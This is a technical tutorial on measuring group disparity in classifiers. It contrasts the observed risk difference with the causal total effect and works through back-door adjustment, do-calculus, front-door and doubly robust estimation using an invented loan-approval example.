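# Interventional fairness and risk difference: two measures of group disparity in classifiers, and why they can disagree

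## Two ways to ask whether a classifier treats groups differently

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a few categories. Banks use classifiers to approve or refuse loans, employers use them to screen applicants, and most of them learn their rules from records of past decisions. If those decisions favoured one group, the learned rules tend to favour it too. Deleting race, sex or religion from the records often fails to help, because other entries can predict them. For example, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a person's address can predict race fairly accurately. Checking whether a classifier treats two groups differently therefore requires examining its decisions as well as its inputs.

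Researchers measure how differently a classifier treats two groups using two similar quantities. The risk difference is the gap between the groups' observed approval rates. The total effect is the gap in approval rates between two hypothetical versions of the whole population, one in which everybody belongs to group 1 and one in which everybody belongs to group 0. Computing the risk difference requires only the records, while computing the total effect usually also requires assumptions about what causes what. The two results can differ in size and in which group has the higher approval rate.

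### The risk difference

Write S for the protected attribute, the characteristic on which someone suspects unequal treatment, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") for the classifier's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for the favourable one. The risk difference is

RD = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0).

The vertical bar means "among people with", so each term is the approval rate inside one group. Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. Loftus and colleagues state it for any number of groups and outcomes by requiring that each decision have the same probability in every group, which makes Ŷ statistically independent of S. The difference in approval rates is also called statistical disparity, parity gap or total variation.

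The impact ratio divides one rate by the other instead of subtracting. It equals 1 exactly when the risk difference is 0, so the two measures always agree on whether a gap exists, but they can give different impressions of how bad it is. For example, approval rates of 2% and 1% are only one percentage point apart, but the first is double the second. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) reports that US courts use the ratio and treat decisions as discriminatory when the protected group's rate falls below 80% of the other group's.

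The risk difference came into machine learning around 2009, through Toon Calders and his co-workers at Eindhoven. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) sought accurate classifiers whose predictions would not reproduce unjustified dependencies in the training data. Such dependencies could come from a biased decision process or from data that several sources had labelled by different criteria. In the same year, Kamiran and Calders used racial discrimination as their example in *Classifying without discriminating*. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) considers both biased decisions and inconsistent labelling. In one of its scenarios, a hospital survey's interviewer around Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than colleagues elsewhere, so a naive model would associate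 living in Eindhoven with anxiety.

That article defines the "discrimination" of a classifier as the favoured group's rate of positive decisions minus the deprived group's. Kamiran and Calders chose a difference because it is the numerator of the standard t-test for comparing two proportions. The test shows whether a gap is likely to be more than chance, while the numerator alone gives the gap's size in units that anybody can read. They conceded that a ratio or a measure from information theory could be defended about as well, but Žliobaitė found that the difference was the most popular measure in the field's early work.

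Kamiran and Calders illustrate the definition with a table of ten job applicants. Four of the five men got a job and two of the five women did, a gap of 40 percentage points. The table also lists the type of job each person applied for. All four applicants for board positions succeeded, including one woman. All three applicants for jobs in education were women, and all three failed. In healthcare, one of the two men succeeded, and so did the only woman. Women therefore did at least as well as men in every type of job that both applied for, though the article doesn't discuss this. Ten rows prove nothing about any employer, but the gap would be the same 40 points whether the employer had marked women down or simply had more places for board members than for teachers.

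Žliobaitė advised against using such a measure alone because it counts every gap between groups as discrimination, whatever the explanation. One remedy in that survey is the "unexplained difference", which subtracts the part of the gap that a legitimate characteristic, such as education, accounts for. Deciding which characteristics justify such a subtraction, and why, requires claims about causes.

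### Arrows, confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose a bank's classifier decides on loans, and let S be religious affiliation. The region where people grew up, Z, influences their affiliation, because many people take up the religion they find around them. It also influences the decision, perhaps because wages differ between regions. Affiliation may affect the decision directly, if the program has it as an input. It may also work by a detour: if a religion discourages borrowing, its members will have short credit histories, and the classifier may score short histories badly. In arrows:

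Z → S  Z → Ŷ  S → Ŷ  S → credit history → Ŷ

Region is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the protected attribute and the decision. It would make approval rates differ between the religious groups even if affiliation had no influence on anything. Credit history is a mediator, meaning that affiliation affects the decision partly by affecting credit history. The type of job in the table of ten applicants was probably a mediator too, since a person's sex can influence which jobs they apply for, but not the other way around.

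The model can also include a variable for whether a person applies to the bank, which both affiliation and income affect. This variable is a collider because two arrows point to it. A collider introduces bias only when someone restricts the data by its value. Suppose affiliation and income are unrelated in the population, but members of group 1 apply at any income while members of group 0 apply only when they are well off. The bank's files include only applicants, so group 0 will look richer than group 1 in those files.

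The classifier is itself the formula for Ŷ, so the mechanism behind the arrows into Ŷ is known, unlike the mechanism by which, for example, a region shapes its inhabitants' religion. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) relies on this when it adds the prediction to a causal graph by drawing an arrow from every input to Ŷ, which leaves the uncertainty in the causal relationships among the inputs.

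### Seeing S = s and setting S = s

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their statistics textbook, distinguish conditioning from intervening, which people often confuse in everyday language. Conditioning on S = 1 means looking only at the people who happen to have S = 1. Intervening means fixing the value of S and letting the consequences follow. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow that points into S and leaving the others in place. In their example, ice cream sales and crime both rise in hot weather. Days with low sales therefore tend to have less crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not prevent any.

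The intervention do(S = s) fixes S at s for everyone in the population and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. P(ŷ | do(s)) is the probability of the decision ŷ under that intervention. In the bank's case, looking only at members of group 1 may select mostly people from one region, because region and affiliation are correlated. Setting S = 1 for everyone leaves the population's regional mix unchanged but changes credit histories, because affiliation affects them.

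The definition also assumes that setting S to a value has no side effects. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention a drug that might work differently on patients who had to take it against their religious objections. If S is religion, do(S = s) is an operation on a model. It does not represent a government decreeing everyone's religion, which would also change other parts of people's lives.

Even unlimited data would not make the causal model unnecessary, as a small example in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) shows. In one model, a fair coin sets Z to 0 or 1, X copies Z, and Y copies X. In a second model the arrows are reversed, so the coin sets Y, X copies Y, and Z copies X. Both models produce the same data, in which the three variables always agree, so anyone who observes X = 0 can be certain that Y = 0. Setting X to 0 also makes Y = 0 in the first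 model, but in the second it has no effect on Y, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The direction of the arrows therefore has to come from something other than the data.

Loftus and colleagues show the effect of a confounder with a system of linear equations, in which Z influences both A (their letter for the protected attribute) and an outcome Y, and A also influences Y. The average of Y among people with A = a depends on the coefficients for all three influences, whereas the average of Y under do(A = a) depends only on the coefficient for A's influence on Y.

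The total effect has the same form as the risk difference, with setting in place of seeing:

TE = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 0)).

The risk difference compares two groups of people, who may differ in much besides S, while the total effect compares the same population under two settings of S. *PC-Fairness* (Wu et al., 2019) defines the total effect as the effect of the attribute on the outcome along all causal paths, so it includes both the direct effect and the effect through credit history. It excludes any association that arises because region affects both affiliation and approval.

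Surveys tend to introduce the two quantities together. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) presents the total effect as the causal version of total variation, while *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (2023) warns that statistical parity is similar to the total effect but "fundamentally different". In an exercise by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, students compute both quantities for a drug and find the parameter values that would bring them closest together. When the causal graph permits, the backdoor adjustment formula gives the total effect from observational data.

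### What "interventional fairness" covers

Researchers have not settled on a name for fairness requirements that use the do-operator. A 2025 review, *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, uses "interventional fairness" for equality between P(ŷ | do(S = 1)) and P(ŷ | do(S = 0)). For a yes-or-no decision, this is equivalent to zero total effect. Salimi and colleagues use the term for a much stricter requirement, that the equality must hold whichever other variables one also fixes by intervention. If it holds for one particular set K of such variables, the property is called K-fairness. They consider the full requirement too restrictive for practical use.

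Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, and Chikahara both credit their definitions to Salimi's work, but they fix only the admissible variables, those through which the protected attribute may legitimately influence the decision. In Zuo and colleagues' example, a construction company hires for strength, which gender affects. They do not count gender's influence through strength as discrimination, so a company that hired on strength alone would pass their test even though gender would have a nonzero total effect on hiring. If no variables are admissible, their definition requires zero total effect.

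The surveys add some confusion. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) calls interventional fairness a "strong version of total effect" and writes it as equality with all the remaining variables fixed at once. This description overstates the test's strength, because a classifier that ignores S and relies entirely on a mediator passes the test as written, even though its total effect may be large. Fixing the mediator blocks the only route by which S could affect the classifier's output. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) also calls interventional fairness a stronger form of the total effect, then lists both under the heading "Interventional Fairness".

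From here on, "interventional fairness criterion" means any requirement that decision rates be equal under do(S = 0) and do(S = 1), whether or not other variables are also fixed. We still call the simplest of these criteria "zero total effect".

### A loan example

In an invented population of 1,000 loan applicants, half are from region 1 (Z = 1) and half from region 0 (Z = 0). In region 1, 80% of applicants belong to religious group 1, so P(S = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.8. In region 0, only 20% do, so P(S = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.2. The classifier approves loans far more often in region 1. Its approval rate for members of group 0 is 0.7 in region 1 and 0.3 in region 0, and for members of group 1 it is 0.6 in region 1 and 0.2 in region 0. These rates already include any effect of religious affiliation through credit history.

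| Approved loans | Group 1 (S = 1) | Group 0 (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 (Z = 1) | 240 of 400 (0.6) | 70 of 100 (0.7) |
| Region 0 (Z = 0) | 20 of 100 (0.2) | 120 of 400 (0.3) |
| Both regions | 260 of 500 (0.52) | 190 of 500 (0.38) |

Each overall rate is an average of the two regional rates, with the group's own regional mix as the weights:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

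P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

The risk difference is therefore 0.52 − 0.38 = +0.14, in favour of group 1. The ratio form also shows a disadvantage for group 0, since 0.38 / 0.52 is about 0.73, which is under the 80% threshold.

The rows for the separate regions show that, in both regions, members of group 1 get loans ten percentage points less often than members of group 0. Group 1 has the higher overall rate only because four fifths of its members come from the region where the bank approves most applications, while four fifths of group 0 come from the region where it refuses most.

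## Computing the effect of a protected attribute from data

The loan table contains four approval rates, one for each group in each region. The risk difference averages them using each group's own regional mix, while the total effect uses weights that come from the causal graph.

### From a graph to a formula

A causal graph splits the probability of any combination of values into a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. With H for credit history, the loan graph gives

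P(z, s, h, ŷ) = P(z) P(s | z) P(h | s) P(ŷ | s, h, z).

Each factor describes one mechanism. P(s | z), for example, describes how people's religion depends on the region where they grew up. The intervention do(S = s) deletes the arrow from region to religion. That factor disappears, and the other three stay as they were:

P(z, h, ŷ | do(s)) = P(z) P(h | s) P(ŷ | s, h, z).

Statisticians call this the truncated factorization. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) states it for any graph. After S is set to s, the joint probability is the original joint probability divided by the probability of s given its direct causes, and every combination in which S has another value has probability zero. Pearl credits Strotz and Wold (1960) with the idea of representing an intervention by "wiping out" an equation.

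The approval rate under the intervention is the sum of this product over all credit histories and regions. Within one region, summing over credit histories turns the last two factors into P(ŷ | s, z), the ordinary approval rate of group s in region z. The result is the backdoor adjustment formula:

P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σz P(ŷ | s, z) P(z).

An arrow from region to credit history would not change it, because the sum over histories would still give P(ŷ | s, z). The observed rate has almost the same form:

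P(ŷ | s) = Σz P(ŷ | s, z) P(z | s).

P(z) is the share of the whole population that comes from region z, and P(z | s) is the share of group s that does. The two are equal if region and religion are unrelated, as they would be if a lottery assigned people's religion. More generally, *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) points out that intervening on S is the same as conditioning on it if S has no causes in the graph. The total effect then equals the risk difference.

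In the loan example, half of the applicants come from each region, so

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

TE = 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10.

| Approval rate | Weight on region 1 | Weight on region 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Under do(S = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Observed in group 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
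| Under do(S = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The bank would approve 400 of the 1,000 applicants if all of them belonged to group 1, and 500 if all of them belonged to group 0. Belonging to group 1 therefore lowers the approval rate by ten percentage points, even though the risk difference is +0.14 in favour of group 1.

### Choosing the variables to adjust for

The formula works for any set of variables that meets Pearl's back-door criterion. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a variable that is not a collider on that path. A path with a collider is also blocked if the set contains neither the collider nor anything the collider affects. A set meets the criterion if it contains nothing that S affects and blocks every path from S to Ŷ that starts with an arrow into S. In the loan graph, the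 only such path is S ← Z → Ŷ, and region blocks it.

The set does not have to include the direct causes of S. In *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a drug study in which socio-economic status influences both whether patients take the drug and how much they weigh, and weight influences recovery. The study recorded weight but not status. Adjusting for weight is enough, because it blocks the path that runs through status. Similarly, if the bank's files omitted region, but region influenced decisions only through wages and religious affiliation did not affect wages, adjusting for wages would give the right total effect. Two sets that meet the criterion must give the same answer, so if their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the graph is wrong.

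Researchers can seldom check the rest of the graph against data. The graph's assumptions are mostly the arrows it leaves out, and Pearl warns that observational studies usually cannot test them. Adding arrows to be safe can make an effect impossible to compute and never makes it easier to compute. Some methods, including Chikahara's, instead use a graph learned partly from data.

### The three rules of do-calculus

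Some effects can be computed even when no recorded set of variables meets the back-door criterion. Pearl's do-calculus handles these cases with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain a do. In the rules below, Y is the outcome, X is the set of variables already fixed by intervention, W is the set of variables only observed, and T is the set of variables the rule acts on. X and W can be empty. The notation Y ⊥ T | X, W means that X and W together block every path between Y and T.

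1. Dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), t, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ T | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X. In words, if T tells us nothing more about Y once X is fixed and W is known, we can leave T out.
2. Exchanging an intervention for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(t), w) = P(y | do(x), t, w) if Y ⊥ T | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of T. Without the arrows out of T, only back-door paths can still connect T to Y. If X and W block them all, setting T and seeing T give the same result.
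3. Dropping an intervention: P(y | do(x), do(t), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ T | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into T. In words, setting T makes no difference if T has no way of influencing Y. One refinement applies when W is not empty: the arrows into a member of T stay if, once the arrows into X are gone, that member is a direct or indirect cause of something in W.

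The backdoor formula takes one use each of rules 2 and 3. Ordinary probability theory gives the starting point:

P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σz P(ŷ | do(s), z) P(z | do(s)).

If we remove the arrows into S, every path between S and region Z runs through the collider Ŷ, which blocks it. Rule 3 therefore turns P(z | do(s)) into P(z), which means that setting people's religion does not change where they grew up. If we instead remove the arrows out of S, the only path between S and Ŷ is S ← Z → Ŷ, and conditioning on region blocks it. Rule 2 therefore turns P(ŷ | do(s), z) into P(ŷ | s, z). Together, these two substitutions give the backdoor formula.

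In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules of do-calculus were enough to derive every effect that the data and the graph determine. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) gives a 2006 proof that they are. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, credits Shpitser and Pearl with a proof from the same year. The result holds when a single dataset covers all the recorded variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, show that it can fail when each dataset covers only some of them. Their example has four recorded variables and three tables, each covering two of the variables. The tables and the graph together determine a further probability that the rules cannot derive. An auditor combining a census of religion by region with a bank's list of decisions by region could face a problem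 of this kind.

### Effects that the data cannot determine

An effect is identifiable if all causal models that fit the graph and produce the same data also give the same effect. Suppose an auditor has a list of the bank's applicants that shows only their religious group and the decision. Half of the applicants belong to each group, and the approval rate is 0.52 in group 1 and 0.38 in the other group. The loan example, where the total effect is −0.10, would produce this list. A population in which region had no influence on anything and membership of group 1 raised the approval rate from 0.38 to 0.52 would produce the same list, but its total effect would be +0.14. A longer list would not help the auditor tell the two populations apart.

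In the pattern behind this problem, which Pearl calls a bow, S affects the outcome and an unrecorded common cause affects both. Some or all of the association between S and the outcome could then be due to the common cause. One can still calculate upper and lower bounds on an effect, as *PC-Fairness* and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) do for fairness measures.

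### A classifier is a known function

Since the classifier is itself the formula for Ŷ, an auditor with access to it can run it on any input. *PC-Fairness* takes the causal model of the historical decisions and replaces the function that produced them with the classifier, while the rest of the model stays the same. Let x stand for all the inputs other than S, and let f(s, x) be 1 if the classifier approves an applicant with those inputs and 0 if it refuses. Then

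P(Ŷ = 1 | do(s)) = Σx f(s, x) P(x | do(s)).

The classifier f is known, so the uncertain part of the calculation is P(x | do(s)), the distribution the other inputs would have if everybody had S = s. An unrecorded common cause can affect the result only by influencing the inputs.

This formula describes an intervention on the person: somebody's religion changes, and whatever depends on it, such as credit history, changes too. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) uses the total effect on a classifier's prediction in this sense. A much easier test is to edit the entry for religion in each applicant's file, leave everything else alone and run the classifier again. The average change in decisions is then

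Σx [f(1, x) − f(0, x)] P(x).

Audits that swap the names on otherwise identical CVs follow the same idea. The input-level test needs no causal graph of the world, because the classifier is the only mechanism involved. Research on explaining classifiers often works at this level. For example, *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) models a classifier as a two-level graph, with arrows from the features to the output and none between the features. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) likewise assumes that any feature can change without changing the others, but adds that dependencies between features matter for recourse (advising people how to get a different decision). Estimating how a different religion would have affected an applicant also requires those dependencies.

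The two interventions can give very different results for a classifier that does not take the protected attribute as an input. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) calls this omission blindness or treatment parity. Editing the entry for religion cannot change a blind classifier's decisions, so every blind classifier passes the input-level test.

A blind classifier could still have produced the loan table. Suppose that in both regions, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have short credit histories. In region 1, the classifier approves 90% of applicants with long histories and 40% of those with short ones. In region 0, it approves 50% of applicants with long histories and none of those with short ones. The remaining variation comes from inputs unrelated to religion, such as the size of the loan.

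| Approved loans | Long history | Short history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, group 1 | 144 of 160 | 96 of 240 | 240 of 400 |
| Region 1, group 0 | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 70 of 100 |
| Region 0, group 1 | 20 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 20 of 100 |
| Region 0, group 0 | 120 of 240 | 0 of 160 | 120 of 400 |

The totals match the original table, so the total effect is still −0.10. All of it comes from the members of group 1 who would have had longer credit histories if they had belonged to group 0.

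Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues recount that in 2014 a team at Amazon began building a system to score job applicants, which learned from ten years of recruiting data to prefer men. Amazon edited the system to ignore gender but could not rule out that other entries would reveal it, and abandoned the project in 2017. Even a hobby can reveal gender, as in Salimi and colleagues' example of the captain of a women's chess team.

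Blindness does work if the protected attribute affects none of the inputs, because x, and therefore f(x), then has the same distribution under do(S = 0) and do(S = 1). *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proposes intervening on proxies, the variables that stand in for the protected attribute, and proves a similar result for them. A classifier that leaves out the proxy avoids proxy discrimination if no directed path leads from the proxy to any of the classifier's features. Even then, confounding can leave a nonzero risk difference.

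### Adjusting for a mediator

Adjusting for every recorded variable, so that the comparison is between people who are alike in all recorded respects, can hide an effect of the protected attribute. In the blind classifier's table, members of the two groups with the same region and length of credit history have the same approval rate in every case (90%, 40%, 50% and zero). The adjusted difference would therefore be 0 instead of −0.10, because holding credit history fixed blocks the only route by which religion affects the decision.

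Adjusting for a mediator removes only part of the effect if there are other routes. Suppose that a long credit history raised the chance of approval by 30 points instead of 50, and that the classifier also used religion as an input and lowered the chance by 4 points for members of group 1. Short histories are 20 points more common in group 1, so credit history would account for 0.2 × 30 = 6 of the 10 points. Adjusting for it would leave the other 4. Those 4 points measure how differently the classifier treats members of the two groups who have the same credit history, but the total effect is 10 points.

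The adjusted figure can be wrong even for that narrower question. *The Effects of Interventions* gives an example of hiring in which gender affects qualifications, and family income affects both qualifications and the chance of a job offer. Qualifications are then a collider between gender and income. If qualifications are harder for women to obtain, for instance, equally qualified men and women will tend to come from families with different incomes, and income will explain some of the gap in their hiring rates. The textbook's solution is to intervene on qualifications as well as gender, which in this graph means adjusting for income too.

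Mistaking a mediator for a confounder can change the conclusion of an analysis. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) present software that calculates these effects from a dataset, and apply it to recorded incomes in Adult, a US census dataset. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect of gender accounted for about 16 of those points. They then ran an analysis with family relationship and native country as the confounders, and hours and occupation as the mediators. The gap was about 17 points, but the total effect of gender was only half a point, or 3% of the gap. They suggest that the disparity comes mainly from confounding by family relationship.

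That reading is hard to accept. The relationship variable includes the values "husband" and "wife", so a person's sex helps determine it, and adjusting for it violates the back-door criterion. The 3% figure depends on assuming that sex doesn't affect this variable.

### Three estimators

The formulas so far use exact probabilities, but an auditor has a sample of n people. Let Sᵢ, Zᵢ and Ŷᵢ be the group, confounders and decision of person i. The plug-in estimator replaces the approval rates in the backdoor formula with estimates m(s, z) of P(Ŷ = 1 | s, z):

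TE ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [m(1, Zᵢ) − m(0, Zᵢ)].

If the confounders take few values, m can be the observed proportion in each cell of a table. The loan calculation used this method, and Berarducci and colleagues' software uses the same kind of formula. If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample in which the regional shares are fixed, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for the total effect and 3.1 for the risk difference. The estimate of the total effect is less precise partly because it gives more weight to the two cells with only 100 people.

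Tables soon become impractical, since twenty yes-or-no confounders make more than a million combinations. The plug-in estimator then needs a statistical model of how approval depends on group and confounders, and an error in that model usually makes the estimate wrong.

Inverse probability weighting uses a model of group membership instead. The propensity score e(z) is the estimated probability that a person with confounders z belongs to group 1. Each person counts in proportion to how unusual their group is among people like them:

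TE ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [SᵢŶᵢ / e(Zᵢ) − (1 − Sᵢ)Ŷᵢ / (1 − e(Zᵢ))].

In region 1, 80% of applicants belong to group 1, so each of the group's 240 approvals there counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times. In region 0, 20% do, so each of its 20 approvals counts five times. The weighted total is 300 + 100 = 400 out of 1,000, which again gives 0.40. For group 0, the weighted total is 70 × 5 + 120 × 1.25 = 500, which gives 0.50.

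This method doesn't require knowing how region affects the bank's decisions, but it does require good propensity scores and confounders that meet the back-door criterion. *The Effects of Interventions* warns that if the confounders don't meet that criterion, the weighting can introduce more bias than a plain comparison of the groups.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two models. It begins with the plug-in estimate and corrects it with the weighted errors of the approval model. For do(S = 1) it is

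P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1)) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [m(1, Zᵢ) + Sᵢ(Ŷᵢ − m(1, Zᵢ)) / e(Zᵢ)].

The version for do(S = 0) uses m(0, Zᵢ), 1 − Sᵢ and 1 − e(Zᵢ), and the total effect is the difference between the two estimates. The estimator needs both models but gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct.

The loan example shows how the correction works. Suppose an analyst forgets that region matters for approval and sets m(1, z) to 0.52 in both regions. In region 1, this predicts 208 approvals for group 1 when there were 240. The error is +32, which becomes +40 when multiplied by the weight of 1.25. In region 0, it predicts 52 approvals when there were 20, and the error of −32 becomes −160 when multiplied by the weight of 5. The weighted errors sum to −120, or −0.12 per applicant, so the corrected estimate is 0.52 − 0.12 = 0.40.

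Now suppose the approval model is right but the analyst wrongly gives everybody a propensity score of 0.5. The approval model's errors add up to zero within each region, so their weights make no difference and the estimate is again 0.40. If both models ignore region, the estimate is 0.52, the observed rate.

### When a group is missing

All three estimators rely on positivity, the condition that every group occurs at every confounder value that matters. Suppose region 0 had no members of group 1. The approval rate P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Z = 0) would then be unobservable and could be anything from 0 to 1, so the approval rate under do(S = 1) could be anything from 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.5 = 0.80.

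Software may still return a single number when the data contain no members of group 1 in region 0. A plug-in estimate from a table fails visibly because it requires dividing zero by zero, but a plug-in estimate from a regression model extrapolates from region 1. Inverse probability weighting gives 300 / 1,000 = 0.30, as if the bank would refuse every member of group 1 in region 0. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n and gives 300 / 500 = 0.60, as if region 0 were like region 1. The doubly robust estimator has no errors from group 1 in region 0 to correct, so it keeps the approval model's prediction there.

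The estimate is also unreliable when a group is almost absent from a region. If region 0 had one member of group 1 among its 500 applicants, that person's weight would be 500, and the decision about them alone would move the estimate by 50 percentage points.

Access to the classifier can sometimes make up for missing data. In region 0, the blind classifier approves half of the group 0 applicants with long credit histories and none of those with short ones, and it would apply the same rates to group 1. In region 1, 60% of group 1 have short histories. If region has no effect on credit history except through religion, the same percentage would apply in region 0, so the bank would approve 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of group 1 there. This matches the original table, and the calculation would work even if nobody from group 1 lived in region 0.

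### The front-door formula

Credit histories can also make up for missing information about region. Suppose the auditor knows the bank's classifier is blind and has each applicant's religion, credit history and decision, but neither the region nor any input that could stand in for it. No recorded variable then meets the back-door criterion. Pearl's front-door formula works in this case because the whole effect passes through a recorded mediator:

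P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σh P(h | s) Σs′ P(ŷ | h, s′) P(s′).

The inner sum computes the effect of credit history on the decision, using backdoor adjustment for religion. The outer sum multiplies this by the effect of religion on credit history. The symbol s′ runs over both groups, regardless of the value s that the intervention sets.

In the blind classifier's table, ignoring region, the bank approves 82% of long histories and 32% of short ones in group 1. In group 0 it approves 58% and 8%. Each group is half of the population, so the averages are 70% for long histories and 20% for short ones. Therefore

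P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.40

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50.

The total effect is −0.10 again, this time without any data on region.

The formula has three conditions. First, the recorded mediators must carry all of the attribute's effect on the decision, so the classifier must be blind and the data must include every input that the attribute affects. Second, no unblocked back-door path may connect the attribute to the mediators. Third, the attribute must block every back-door path from the mediators to the decision. An arrow from region to credit history would break the last two conditions, and one could easily exist, for example if one region had fewer banks.

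An auditor who can see all of a blind classifier's inputs seldom needs the front-door formula. If region affects decisions only through wages and other inputs that religion does not affect, adjusting for those inputs meets the back-door criterion. The front-door formula is more useful to an outsider, such as a regulator who has credit histories and decisions but not the rest of the bank's files.

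## Common causes of group membership and the decision

In the loan example, region accounts for the 24-percentage-point gap between the risk difference of +0.14 and the total effect of −0.10. Without such a common cause, the two measures would agree.

### When the two measures are equal

As in the case of a lottery that assigns people's religion, the total effect equals the risk difference whenever S has no causes, recorded or unrecorded, and the records are a random sample of the population. Every path from S to Ŷ then starts with an arrow out of S, so there are no back-door paths to block, and rule 2 of the do-calculus gives

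P(ŷ | do(s)) = P(ŷ | s).

Demographic parity and zero total effect are then the same requirement, which anyone can check by counting. The measures also agree if S has causes that influence the decision only through S. For example, region could influence people's religion without making the measures differ, as long as it didn't affect the bank's decisions in any other way. Even without a common cause, the measures can differ if the data contain only selected records, which the next section covers.

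Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. Their graph has no arrow into gender, so the total effect of gender is also 14 points. They describe two models that would produce this gap. In one, the university ignores gender, but men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, where the admission rate is 70 points higher than in arts departments. In the other, the university ignores the department and favours men by 14 points. RD and TE are 0.14 in both models, so their agreement doesn't show whether the university took gender into account.

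### What a confounder adds

The spurious effect is the part of the risk difference that does not come from S causing the decision:

RD = TE + spurious effect.

Subtracting the backdoor formula from the observed rate shows how it arises:

P(ŷ | s) − P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σz P(ŷ | s, z) [P(z | s) − P(z)].

The square brackets contain the difference between the group's regional mix and the whole population's. A larger share of group 1 than of the population comes from the favoured region, so the group's observed approval rate is 12 points higher than its rate under intervention (0.52 against 0.40). Group 0 has a smaller share from that region, so its observed rate is 12 points lower (0.38 against 0.50). The spurious effect is therefore 0.12 − (−0.12) = 0.24. Adding it to the difference under intervention, −0.10, gives the observed difference of 0.14. Changing people's religion would not change the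 spurious effect, because region comes before religion in the graph. *Fair Enough?* (2023) likewise describes spurious effects as "not causally after A, but before it".

Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, call this quantity confounding bias and derive a formula for it when S, Z and Ŷ each have two possible values. For groups of equal size, the bias is

(1 − P(z₀ | s₀) − P(z₁)) × (α − β + γ − δ).

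| Term | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| P(z₀ \| s₀) | Share of group 0 that comes from region 0 | 0.8 |
| P(z₁) | Share of all applicants who come from region 1 | 0.5 |
| α | Approval rate of group 0 in region 0 | 0.3 |
| β | Approval rate of group 0 in region 1 | 0.7 |
| γ | Approval rate of group 1 in region 0 | 0.2 |
| δ | Approval rate of group 1 in region 1 | 0.6 |

With the bank's figures, this is (1 − 0.8 − 0.5) × (0.3 − 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.6) = (−0.3) × (−0.8) = 0.24.

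An equivalent version is easier to read and works for groups of any size:

[P(z₁ | s₁) − P(z₁ | s₀)] × [P(s₀)(δ − γ) + P(s₁)(β − α)].

The first bracket is how much more common region 1 is in group 1 than in group 0, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The second is the average advantage of coming from region 1, here 0.4 in both groups. A confounder therefore creates a large gap only if it is strongly related to both group membership and the decision. The average weights each group's advantage by the size of the other group, because a small group's regional mix can differ more from the population's than a large group's can. This version agrees with the general formula in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, although the proof there has the wrong denominator in its intermediate steps.

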